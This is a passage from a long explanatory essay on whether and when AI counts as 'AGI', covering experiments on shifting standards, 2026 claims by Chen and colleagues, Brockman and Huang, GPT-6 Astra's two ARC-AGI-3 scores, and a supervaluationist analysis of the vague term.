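ARC-AGI has had three versions in seven years, but the order of events suggests that its makers were not simply replacing it whenever a machine passed it. Chollet was already describing ARC-AGI-2 when he reported o3's score, and he predicted that o3 would do badly on it. The organisers previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when the best models were still failing most of ARC-AGI-2. They also had a reason to replace the original set that was unrelated to o3. Together, the entries to a 2020 contest, many of which tried huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted, had solved about half of the set's hidden puzzles. That was evidence that a program could solve many of the puzzles without the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

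### Experiments on shifting standards

None of these histories can show whether people raise the standard for intelligence because they have learned something or because they feel threatened. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes experiments in which the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested the second possibility. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a personality or feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the same division. In the main test, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

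Participants did not give lower ratings to logic or language, though Santoro and Monin had expected them to. McCorduck and Tesler described the AI effect as a tendency to downgrade what machines can do, but Santoro and Monin use the name for a tendency to put more weight on what machines can't do. They also asked what is essential to being *human*, and someone can think love is essential to that without thinking it has anything to do with intelligence. The result itself seems solid. Santoro and Monin report it across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. But samples that large can detect quite small differences, so the experiments are better evidence that opinions shift than that they shift by much.

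All of those participants read about AI before ChatGPT became popular, and using it may have a different effect. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, they rated their own ability to act and feel more highly, but were less likely to think these abilities were uniquely human. This suggests that some people become more willing to attribute such abilities to machines once they see what the machines produce. The two findings are compatible, since a trait can be essential to people without being unique to them.

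*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) suggests a mechanism that doesn't involve feeling threatened. The researchers showed Harvard students a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purplish dots blue, though they had earlier said those dots were not blue. When blue dots became common, the opposite happened. Later studies used threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

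| Study | Students | How common the instances were | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots, becoming rare | 21 | from 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| Blue dots, becoming common | 22 | from 6% to 50% | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| Threatening faces, becoming rare | 48 | from 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| Unethical proposals, becoming rare | 84 | from 33% to 4% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

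In each study, about half of the students saw the mix change and the rest saw a constant mix. The coefficient comes from a statistical model that compares the two groups, and it is positive where the category widened and negative where it narrowed. The coefficients aren't percentages and the rows use different scales, so the 12.50 for dots doesn't mean the change was more than twice as big as for faces. In a further study of 91 students, the category still widened when the researchers told students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five who were most consistent.

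The closest parallel to AI is the case where blue dots became common. If "intelligent" behaves like "blue", people will apply it more strictly as capable machines become ordinary. As AI systems make fewer gross blunders, people might also widen their idea of failure and treat smaller slips as proof that the systems understand nothing. But these are analogies, and the effect doesn't appear in every task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag, rarity usually has the reverse effect, making people less willing to call a doubtful item a target.

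The experiments are weak evidence about experts. A student judging a dot has half a second, has no written definition and doesn't have to give reasons, whereas an AI researcher can reread what she published in 1979 and explain what she has learned since. Still, some students couldn't stay consistent even when offered money, which suggests that good intentions aren't enough and that an expert would be wise to write her standard down. *Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to professional judgement because it covers reviews on the art site Artnet, as well as Reddit discussions and an experiment. It reports that exposure to AI-made art changes the criteria people use to judge human-made art. But this is evidence about taste, which critics don't claim is a fixed standard.

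### The proxy-test defence

The best defence of raising the standard is that the old task was only a proxy for intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. A machine can pass a proxy test without using intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that o3 is not AGI, says that intelligence produces skills and should not be confused with them. On this view, intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals in new and unknown conditions, so skill at one known task is weak evidence of it.

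The names of tests make the confusion worse. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell complains that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When a machine beats people on a test of "reading comprehension", the result sounds as if the machine understands what it reads, but it may have learned a shortcut, such as a tendency for the right answers to contain the word "not".

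Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of intelligence once a shortcut is known. Suppose Paul gives a new machine a 0.10 chance of being generally intelligent. He thinks an intelligent machine would pass a certain test with probability 0.90, and any other machine with probability 0.01. If the machine passes, his credence should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 0.91. Paul then learns that simple trial and error passes the test half the time, so he raises the 0.01 to 0.50. His credence should now be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 0.17, even though the machine's score hasn't changed.

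The defence works only if there is some evidence of a shortcut. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it chose its moves, but nobody can describe in comparable detail how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a critic who says "it's only pattern matching" is often guessing. Critics can check for a shortcut by changing the task slightly. If a system solves a puzzle but fails when the colours are swapped, it probably never found the rule. If it solves every such variation, the critic needs a better argument than that systems have used shortcuts on other tests.

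But a critic could use this defence forever. Suppose Paul says that AGI requires doing 83 percent of professional tasks when the best system does 80, and 95 percent when it does 92. If he keeps the requirement three points ahead, no machine will prove him wrong until he can raise it no further. He might have a sensible reason for each revision, but his claim that "this isn't AGI" isn't testable unless he can say what *would* be enough. Jones and Bergen think that no single test of intelligence could be decisive, and a critic who agrees can name a combination of tests. A critic who thinks, like Block, that no amount of intelligent behaviour would be enough should say what he would need to find inside the machine.

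Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. "Easy" and "ordinary" are vague, and someone has to decide how long people should keep trying. Still, this criterion commits him to accepting that AGI has arrived if people try hard to devise such tasks and fail, which is a firmer commitment than most critics have made.

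### When the accusation is fair

The charge of moving the goalposts can be as hard to refute as the shifting objections it is aimed at. If every objection to a claim of machine intelligence is treated as a symptom of the AI effect, those who make such claims never have to answer one. *Summits and Goalposts* calls the charge "too quick" and compares raising the standard for intelligence to finding a false summit. A climber who reaches what looked like the top and then sees higher ground was mistaken about where the summit was. Abilities that once seemed sufficient for reasoning or understanding may likewise turn out not to be, and sometimes the only way to find out is to build a machine that has them.

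The charge also tends to treat many people as one. The people who said that chess needed intelligence are mostly not the people who now say that conversation doesn't prove it. To accuse Paul of the AI effect without blaming him for other people's predictions, Ines should be able to show that he once accepted 90 percent as enough and that he has learned nothing since about how the machine gets its results.

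## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

In 2026, several prominent people announced that AI had already met the standard for AGI. Their critics accused them of lowering the standard, whereas people who deny that a machine is intelligent are often accused of raising it.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They grant that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can manage without one because they recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site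 Daily Nous, quotes much of the argument.

People judge whether others understand something without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is olympiad gold medals and doctorate-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the middle tier, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't think a model needs a body or goals of its own, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

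The inference from clear cases to language models is weaker than it looks. Ines and Paul also agree about humans and pocket calculators, but their agreement doesn't help them classify a machine that does 92 percent of professional tasks. If AGI has no sharp boundary, the models of early 2026 may have been borderline cases, so the argument depends mostly on the comparison with people.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to that comparison in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argued that expecting more evidence from a machine isn't bias, because the fact that an answer came from an unaided human is itself evidence. A teenager who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly plan a journey and learn a summer job. We know this from long experience of teenagers. We have no such experience of language models, so we can infer less from the same medal about what else a model can do.

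Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it "anthropocentric bias" to require abilities that involve a body. If they reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, their conclusion depends on which tasks count as cognitive, and people can disagree about that too.

The best-known reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, says that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range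 of environments. They add that companies increasingly train their systems on test questions or close imitations of them, so a system that scores high may not do as well in ordinary use.

The charge of redefinition is only partly fair. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. That standard concerns useful work and predates Legg and Hutter's definition by ten years. Gubrud's paper had little influence, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues may still be right about what later AGI researchers meant. But Legg himself said in 2025 that an AGI is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, which is very close to Chen and colleagues' starting point.

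Their evidence is also mixed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite 2023 studies to show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but those studies are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Their stronger evidence is an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour is no evidence about whether the underlying process is intelligent. That seems too strong, because the experimenters found the difference by looking at behaviour more closely.

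Neither side denies that the models do well on hard examinations or that they make strange mistakes. The two sides disagree about how reliable a system must be in unfamiliar conditions to count as generally intelligent. This is partly a question of definition, but it would be easier to discuss if someone had measured the models' reliability.

### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, and now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

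Brockman was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a claim about how people use the word, and a survey could test it, though he didn't cite one. If the weights in the worked example were shares of the public, 20 percent of people would put the threshold at 80 percent of professional tasks, 50 percent at 90 and 30 percent at 95. The machine that does 92 percent of those tasks would then have crossed the threshold of 70 percent of people, and the other 30 percent, including Paul, could still deny that it was AGI.

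Earlier in the year, he had come closer to stating a standard. R&D World quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there", which could mean that OpenAI was most of the way to AGI or that he was fairly confident AGI had arrived. He then predicted AGI within a couple of years, and described it as uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Such tests may be harder than ordinary office work, but the score doesn't seem to show that Astra can do "almost any" task.

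On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, went further and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang also said in his post how many more Nvidia chips were on the way. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

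Huang had already claimed in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had arrived. Fridman's proposed test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." He said a briefly popular app would be enough, but put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Kahn notes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, because most definitions of AGI require a far wider range of abilities than building a successful business does.

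If Huang was still using Fridman's test in September, then by his own account AGI had already existed for at least five months, so it did not arrive with Astra. If he had switched to a stricter test, he didn't say what it was.

The AGI Society, a research association, examined both men's statements on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, that definition leaves open which humans and how much smarter. In the Stratechery interview, he says that people have their own definitions and loosely describes "a real AI" as something that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs.

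The AGI Society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Someone who counts the proof as evidence of Astra's generality is judging OpenAI's systems as a group.

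Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester agreed that Huang hadn't defined AGI, but still declared that it had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm published in August 2025, which require a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. Forrester deserves credit for publishing these beforehand, but its lowest stage of AGI only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd description of general intelligence. Forrester itself says that Astra only just meets the self-learning criterion, and calls collaboration "the thin leg". Words such as "effectively" and "collaborate" also leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies the criteria.

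Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two men agreed that success on eight of these very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Several are extremely hard, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. But they published the list at the end of 2024, about eight months before Forrester published its criteria, so Marcus didn't invent it in response to Astra. A better complaint is that Marcus has two standards and can cite whichever one a new model fails. The other is the 2025 definition that he helped Dan Hendrycks and colleagues write, under which GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

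AI researchers also disagreed with each other. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel says that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so he counts those models as AGI even though they could barely write a sensible paragraph.

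### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the September argument was about Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two best scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got them with different "harnesses", the software that shows the model the state of a game and passes back its moves.

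The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. At the "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less than half as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard harness score of 62.7 percent. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which The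 Next Web itself had published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

A decent argument for the higher score is that a person playing one of these games doesn't forget her train of thought after every move. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was holding Sol back. It was responding to Sol's low scores, but it had at least stated its preferred standard five weeks before Astra's results came out. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and that comparisons between companies need a shared set-up. It now publishes both scores. The adapter score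 is probably more useful for choosing a product, but ARC Prize's condition for AGI concerns the Standard harness, and Astra still fails a good part of the test with that harness.

ARC Prize did not conclude from either score that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of the skills humans can acquire.

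The "as efficiently" part of ARC Prize's definition is harder to judge because it doesn't specify how to measure efficiency. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, so by that measure it learns these games more efficiently than people do. But if training text also counts, as Bach thinks it should, Astra is far less efficient than any human.

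The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. These may be useful things to measure, but most people can't do them either. Chollet's 2024 criterion concerns only tasks that ordinary humans find easy, so by that standard, failing a test of innovation that most people would also fail won't count against Astra's successors.

### Six definitions and one model

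The table compares Astra with six proposed definitions or tests. "Not tested" means nobody had measured Astra by that standard at the time of the September argument.

| Definition or test | What it measures | Where its line lies | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Whether highly autonomous systems outperform humans at economically valuable work | "Most" such work | Not tested on work as a whole; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, by OpenAI's own figures |
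| Legg and Hutter | Success at achieving goals across a broad range of environments | No line, only a scale | Not tested |
| DeepMind's levels | Breadth and level of performance, rated separately | Several lines; "competent" begins at the median skilled adult | Not tested |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | How efficiently a system acquires new skills | Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which covers only one kind of task |
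| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ability in ten cognitive domains | The level of a well-educated adult in all ten | Not tested; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten very different tasks | Eight of the ten | Not tested on the full list |

No one can use Legg and Hutter's definition to determine whether a machine is AGI. Their formula adds up an agent's expected success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment is weighted by 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count most. There is no general method for calculating K, and the definition doesn't include a threshold score for AGI.

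OpenAI's charter sets a threshold for AGI, but applying it requires a list of economically valuable work and a way of weighting the items. A model that does most office work might qualify if the work is weighted by wages, but might not if it is weighted by hours worked, because people spend many of their working hours on care, cleaning, building and transport.

Only Chollet's definition had been directly tested on Astra, and the people who ran the test declined to conclude that Astra was AGI. Ines and Paul know exactly what their machine can do and disagree only about the word. In the September argument, Huang and Marcus also lacked most of the measurements needed for their preferred definitions, so agreeing on a meaning of "AGI" would not have told them whether Astra had reached it.

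### Disagreement near the boundary

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that disputes over whether AGI has arrived don't show that the term is meaningless. He compared them to disputes during a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People disagree more about whether the car has arrived as it gets closer, but that doesn't show that "the Bay Area" is meaningless.

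This seems right, and it fits the worked example. Ines and Paul agree that AGI hasn't arrived if the best system does 40 percent of professional tasks. They start to argue at around 80 percent, where the system counts as AGI under some acceptable thresholds but not others. If the word had no meaning, they could argue just as easily at 40 percent.

But more disagreement doesn't prove that AGI is close. People were already arguing in 2023 about whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, though it scores only 27 percent under the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues. Disputes also grow when more money depends on the answer.

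The passengers in Irving's car can look at a map and agree on where they are, but most of the proposed measures of AGI have no results for Astra, and the results that exist measure different things. The comparison also suggests that the argument should die down once the car is well inside the region, which will happen only if the passengers had the same destination in mind. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. A machine that does every professional task won't settle the argument for someone who is waiting for a conscious one.

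## Supervaluationism: truth on every acceptable boundary

If we set aside, for now, definitions of AGI that require consciousness, a system that does 97 percent of professional tasks is AGI whether the threshold is 80, 90 or 95 percent. Nobody has to choose among those thresholds before calling it AGI. Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness that starts from this observation. Philosophers proposed versions of it in the 1950s, and Fine gave the classic statement in 1975.

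Fine treated vagueness as a gap in meaning. Usage settles the clear cases and leaves the others open, and a precisification is one way of settling the rest. It can decide a borderline case either way, but it can't reverse a clear one. A threshold of 5 percent for "AGI" would count a very feeble program as AGI, so it would change the word's meaning rather than complete it. Fine compared a vague expression to an unfinished picture with marginal notes on how to complete it. The acceptable precisifications, which he called "admissible", are the completions consistent with the notes.

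*Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (Williamson 2018), which criticises the theory, defines a statement as supertrue if it is true on every acceptable precisification, superfalse if it is false on every one, and borderline if it is true on some and false on others. Standard supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth, so they hold that a borderline statement is neither true nor false. Fine called this a principle of non-pedantry, on which truth is secure "if it does not turn upon what one means".

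The table applies this to Ines and Paul's 92 percent machine and to two other systems.

| Statement | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 95 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that does 97% is AGI | true | true | true | supertrue |
| A system that does 60% is AGI | false | false | false | superfalse |
| The 92% machine is AGI | true | true | false | neither |
| The 92% machine is not AGI | false | false | true | neither |
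| The 92% machine is AGI or it is not | true | true | true | supertrue |
| Ines and Paul were both right | false | false | false | superfalse |

Two of the three thresholds favour Ines, but that doesn't make her claim true or even mostly true, because one acceptable threshold is enough to block it. (What credence to give such a claim is a separate question.)

The last row shows a limit on choosing a threshold after the event. Ines and Paul can each find a reading that makes them right, but no single reading makes them both right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the method works only if each word keeps the same interpretation throughout a sentence. An ambiguous word can sometimes change meaning partway through, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". "Ines was right about AGI and so was Paul" would be true only if "AGI" changed meaning in a similar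 way, which vague words don't easily allow.

### Penumbral connections

Fine argued that even if we give borderline statements a third value, "indefinite", we can't always work out the value of a longer statement from the values of its parts. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red, which is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, because an acceptable way of drawing the boundaries would make it true. But "the blob is pink and red", which also joins two indefinite statements, is false, because no acceptable way of drawing the boundaries makes the blob both colours.

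Fine called such links penumbral connections, the penumbra being the region of borderline cases. Some hold between borderline cases of a single word. For example, if Herbert is bald, then so is a man with fewer hairs. Others hold between different words, such as "red" and "pink": if the blob is red, it isn't pink.

"AGI" has both kinds. If the 92 percent machine is AGI, then a machine that can do all the same tasks and more, and is no worse in any other respect, is AGI too. If a machine is superintelligent, in the sense of surpassing people in every domain, then it is AGI. These statements hold on every acceptable reading, so people can use them without agreeing on a definition. Even without knowing where AGI begins, we can tell that someone must have made a mistake if they say that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and that a later model, better in every respect, is not.

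Penumbral connections can also show that a proposed definition isn't a precisification of the ordinary word. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for example, reportedly includes a $100 billion profit test for AGI. One machine could pass this test while another that was better in every respect failed it because rivals had cut their prices. The worse machine would then be AGI under the contract and the better one would not, which is a good reason to treat the contract's use of "AGI" as a separate sense.

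Supervaluationism helps much less when two systems are better at different things. The first section's broad but less reliable system and its narrower, more reliable alternative are an example. If the threshold for AGI is a combined score of 80, only the reliable system qualifies on a plain average, but only the broad one qualifies if breadth counts three times as much as reliability. If both ways of combining the scores are acceptable, then "if the broad system is AGI, so is the reliable one" isn't supertrue, and neither is the reverse.

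D'Ambrosio and Hedden hold that in such pairs one system is at least as general as the other, but it is indeterminate which. Their view fits well here, because each rule ranks one of the two at least as high as the other, but the rules disagree about which. A third system, as broad as the broader one and as reliable as the more reliable one, would be AGI if either of them was. But real models are often uneven, so requiring one model to be better in every respect will leave many comparisons open.

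### Some threshold, but no particular one

The sorites argument about the row of 1,001 systems depends on the premise that if system *n* is not AGI, then system *n* + 1 isn't either. With the threshold at 80, this premise fails between systems 799 and 800; at 90, between 899 and 900; and at 95, between 949 and 950. Since the premise is false on every acceptable threshold, it is superfalse. The argument therefore fails without any change to ordinary logic.

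However, no single step is false at every threshold. "If system 899 is not AGI, then system 900 isn't either" is false when the threshold is 90 but true when it is 80 or 95, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for the steps at 799 and 949, while the other 997 steps are true at all three thresholds. (With a more realistic set of thresholds, many more steps would be neither true nor false.) So it is supertrue that some system in the row is the first AGI, but it is not supertrue of any particular system that it is the first.

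Fine suggested two reasons why people nevertheless find the premise so convincing. First, any particular step seems an arbitrary place for the change, though this also happens without vagueness, as when one straw breaks a camel's back. Second, the step that fails differs between precisifications, so someone who checks the steps one at a time never finds the failing step and may conclude that there isn't one.

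The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about honesty, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a threshold, though no candidate is definitely it, and when pressed adds that he doesn't mean a sharp one. But similar claims can be harmless. If Paul owes Ines a bottle of wine, he owes her some bottle, though no particular bottle need be the one he owes her. The comparison isn't perfect, since the word "owes" makes it obvious that the choice is still open, and nothing in "Some system is the first AGI" does that.

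"It is AGI or it is not" raises the same difficulty. Fine defended sentences of this form with an example. Suppose John has gone fishing and someone says "John went to the bank". The sentence is true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a place that keeps money. But "John went to the bank or he did not" is true in either sense, so the speaker doesn't have to say which she meant. The philosopher Michael Tye objected that this shows only that the sentence *would* be true once somebody had chosen a sense, not that it is true already.

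In Ines and Paul's bet, "one of them won" is supertrue, because exactly one of them wins at each threshold. But neither "Ines won" nor "Paul won" is true, so a friend who holds the stakes has nobody to pay. This combination is hard to believe if "one of them won" reports a fact about the world. It is easier to accept if the sentence is a remark about classification, meaning that any acceptable boundary would produce a winner. Giving up "A or not A" has drawbacks too. Fine pointed out that people would then also have to give up either "if A, then A" or the standard definition of "if" in terms of "or" and "not", and that intuition doesn't settle which.

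### Objections about truth and inference

Normally, the sentence "the machine is AGI" is true if and only if the machine is AGI. Williamson argued in his 1994 book *Vagueness* that supervaluationists can't accept this principle for borderline cases. They say that the 92 percent machine either is AGI or is not. If it is, then by the principle the sentence "it is AGI" is true, and if it isn't, then the sentence "it is not AGI" is true. So one of the two sentences must be true, but supervaluationists deny that either is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Vagueness* quotes a line from the book in which he concludes that ordinary truth obeys the principle and is not supertruth.

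Rosanna Keefe answered objections of this kind in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), she holds that the usual arguments for the principle are circular because they assume that every sentence is either true or false. She adds that something close to the principle survives. Anyone entitled to assert that the machine is AGI may infer that "the machine is AGI" is true, and vice versa. This seems a fair reply, but it means that "true" no longer works quite as people expect.

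Supervaluationists use "definitely AGI" to mean AGI on every acceptable precisification. On the simplest version of the theory, "it is definitely AGI" follows from "it is AGI", because whenever the plain statement is supertrue, so is the one with "definitely". In ordinary logic, if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B". That rule would take us from "the 92 percent machine is not definitely AGI", which is true, to "it is not AGI", which isn't true. So supervaluationists have to restrict the rule, along with several others that mathematicians use routinely.

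Keefe thought this fairly harmless, because the rules break down only in the presence of "definitely" and similar words. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara then found cases without any such word. Williamson presents one about tall people, which carries over to AGI:

- System A is AGI and system B is not. Therefore A does over a tenth of a percentage point more of the tasks than B.
- System A is AGI, and it does at most a tenth of a percentage point more of the tasks than B. Therefore B is AGI.

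If it is supertrue that A is AGI and that B isn't, then A does at least 95 percent of the tasks and B does less than 80. Supervaluationists should therefore accept the argument from "A is AGI and B isn't" to "A and B differ by more than a tenth of a point". But they have to reject the argument from "A is AGI, and A and B differ by no more than a tenth of a point" to "B is AGI", since repeating it would eventually classify a pocket calculator as AGI. It fails, for instance, when A does 95 percent and B does 94.9. Yet ordinary reasoners would treat the two arguments as equivalent. Williamson adds that most people would avoid the problem by refusing to accept the first argument.

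Keefe's remedy is to add "definitely" to the rules, so that they apply only to what is definitely so. Weatherson objects that these rules are too weak to prove even "if *p*, then *p*". Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, prefers to redefine a good argument as one that preserves truth on each precisification taken separately. If the threshold is 95 percent, a system that does 95 percent is AGI, one that does 94.9 percent isn't, and the gap between them is no more than a tenth of a percentage point. So the argument about the gap also fails, and the ordinary rules can stay as they are.

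Williamson replies that supervaluationists who accept this definition can't be serious about identifying truth with supertruth. He seems to be right, but we can talk sensibly about AGI without identifying the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest proposal by Nicholas Smith, who suggests calling a sentence "simply true" if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. He treats this as a way of talking and makes no claim about what truth is.

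### Who decides which boundaries are acceptable?

The worked example assumes that no acceptable threshold is below 80. But if 80 is acceptable, it is hard to see why 79.9 isn't, and the same reasoning applies to 79.8. "Acceptable" is itself vague, with its own sorites series. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the line between clear and borderline cases is also unclear. This is awkward for supervaluationists, who wanted to avoid a sharp line between AGI and everything else but seem to have ended up with two, one at each end of the borderline region. Soames (2023), in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates*, reports that many regard this as the chief difficulty for theories of this general kind, though he thinks it is more tractable than they do.

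Keefe answers that there is no precise and unique set of acceptable precisifications. The word "acceptable" itself has several precisifications, and the theory applies to it in the same way as to "AGI". Weatherson objects that however someone makes "acceptable" precise, there is exactly one set of acceptable precisifications. So it is supertrue that there is exactly one such set, which Keefe wanted to deny. She could say that no particular set is the right one, just as no particular threshold is. But then the theory must again rely on "some, but no particular one", the part that people find hardest to believe. Fine has since given up supervaluationism.

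For a word like "tall", higher-order vagueness rarely matters in practice. People may hesitate over the edges of the borderline region, but hardly anyone thinks that a man of 150 centimetres is tall. People disagree much more about "AGI". Suppose one group accepts only the thresholds 80 and 90, a second accepts 80, 90 and 95, and a third accepts only 95. The groups then disagree even about whether the 92 percent machine is a borderline case. It is definitely AGI for the first group, borderline for the second, and definitely not AGI for the third.

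People actually disagree more widely than this about what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models, while others won't call anything AGI unless it is conscious. If both readings are acceptable, everything from those early models to an unconscious machine that does every professional task is borderline, and almost no interesting claim about AGI is supertrue. If people may reject readings as they please, they can make their own claims supertrue by declaring that their opponents don't understand the word. Instead of choosing a threshold after the event, they would choose which thresholds are acceptable, and the same problem would return.

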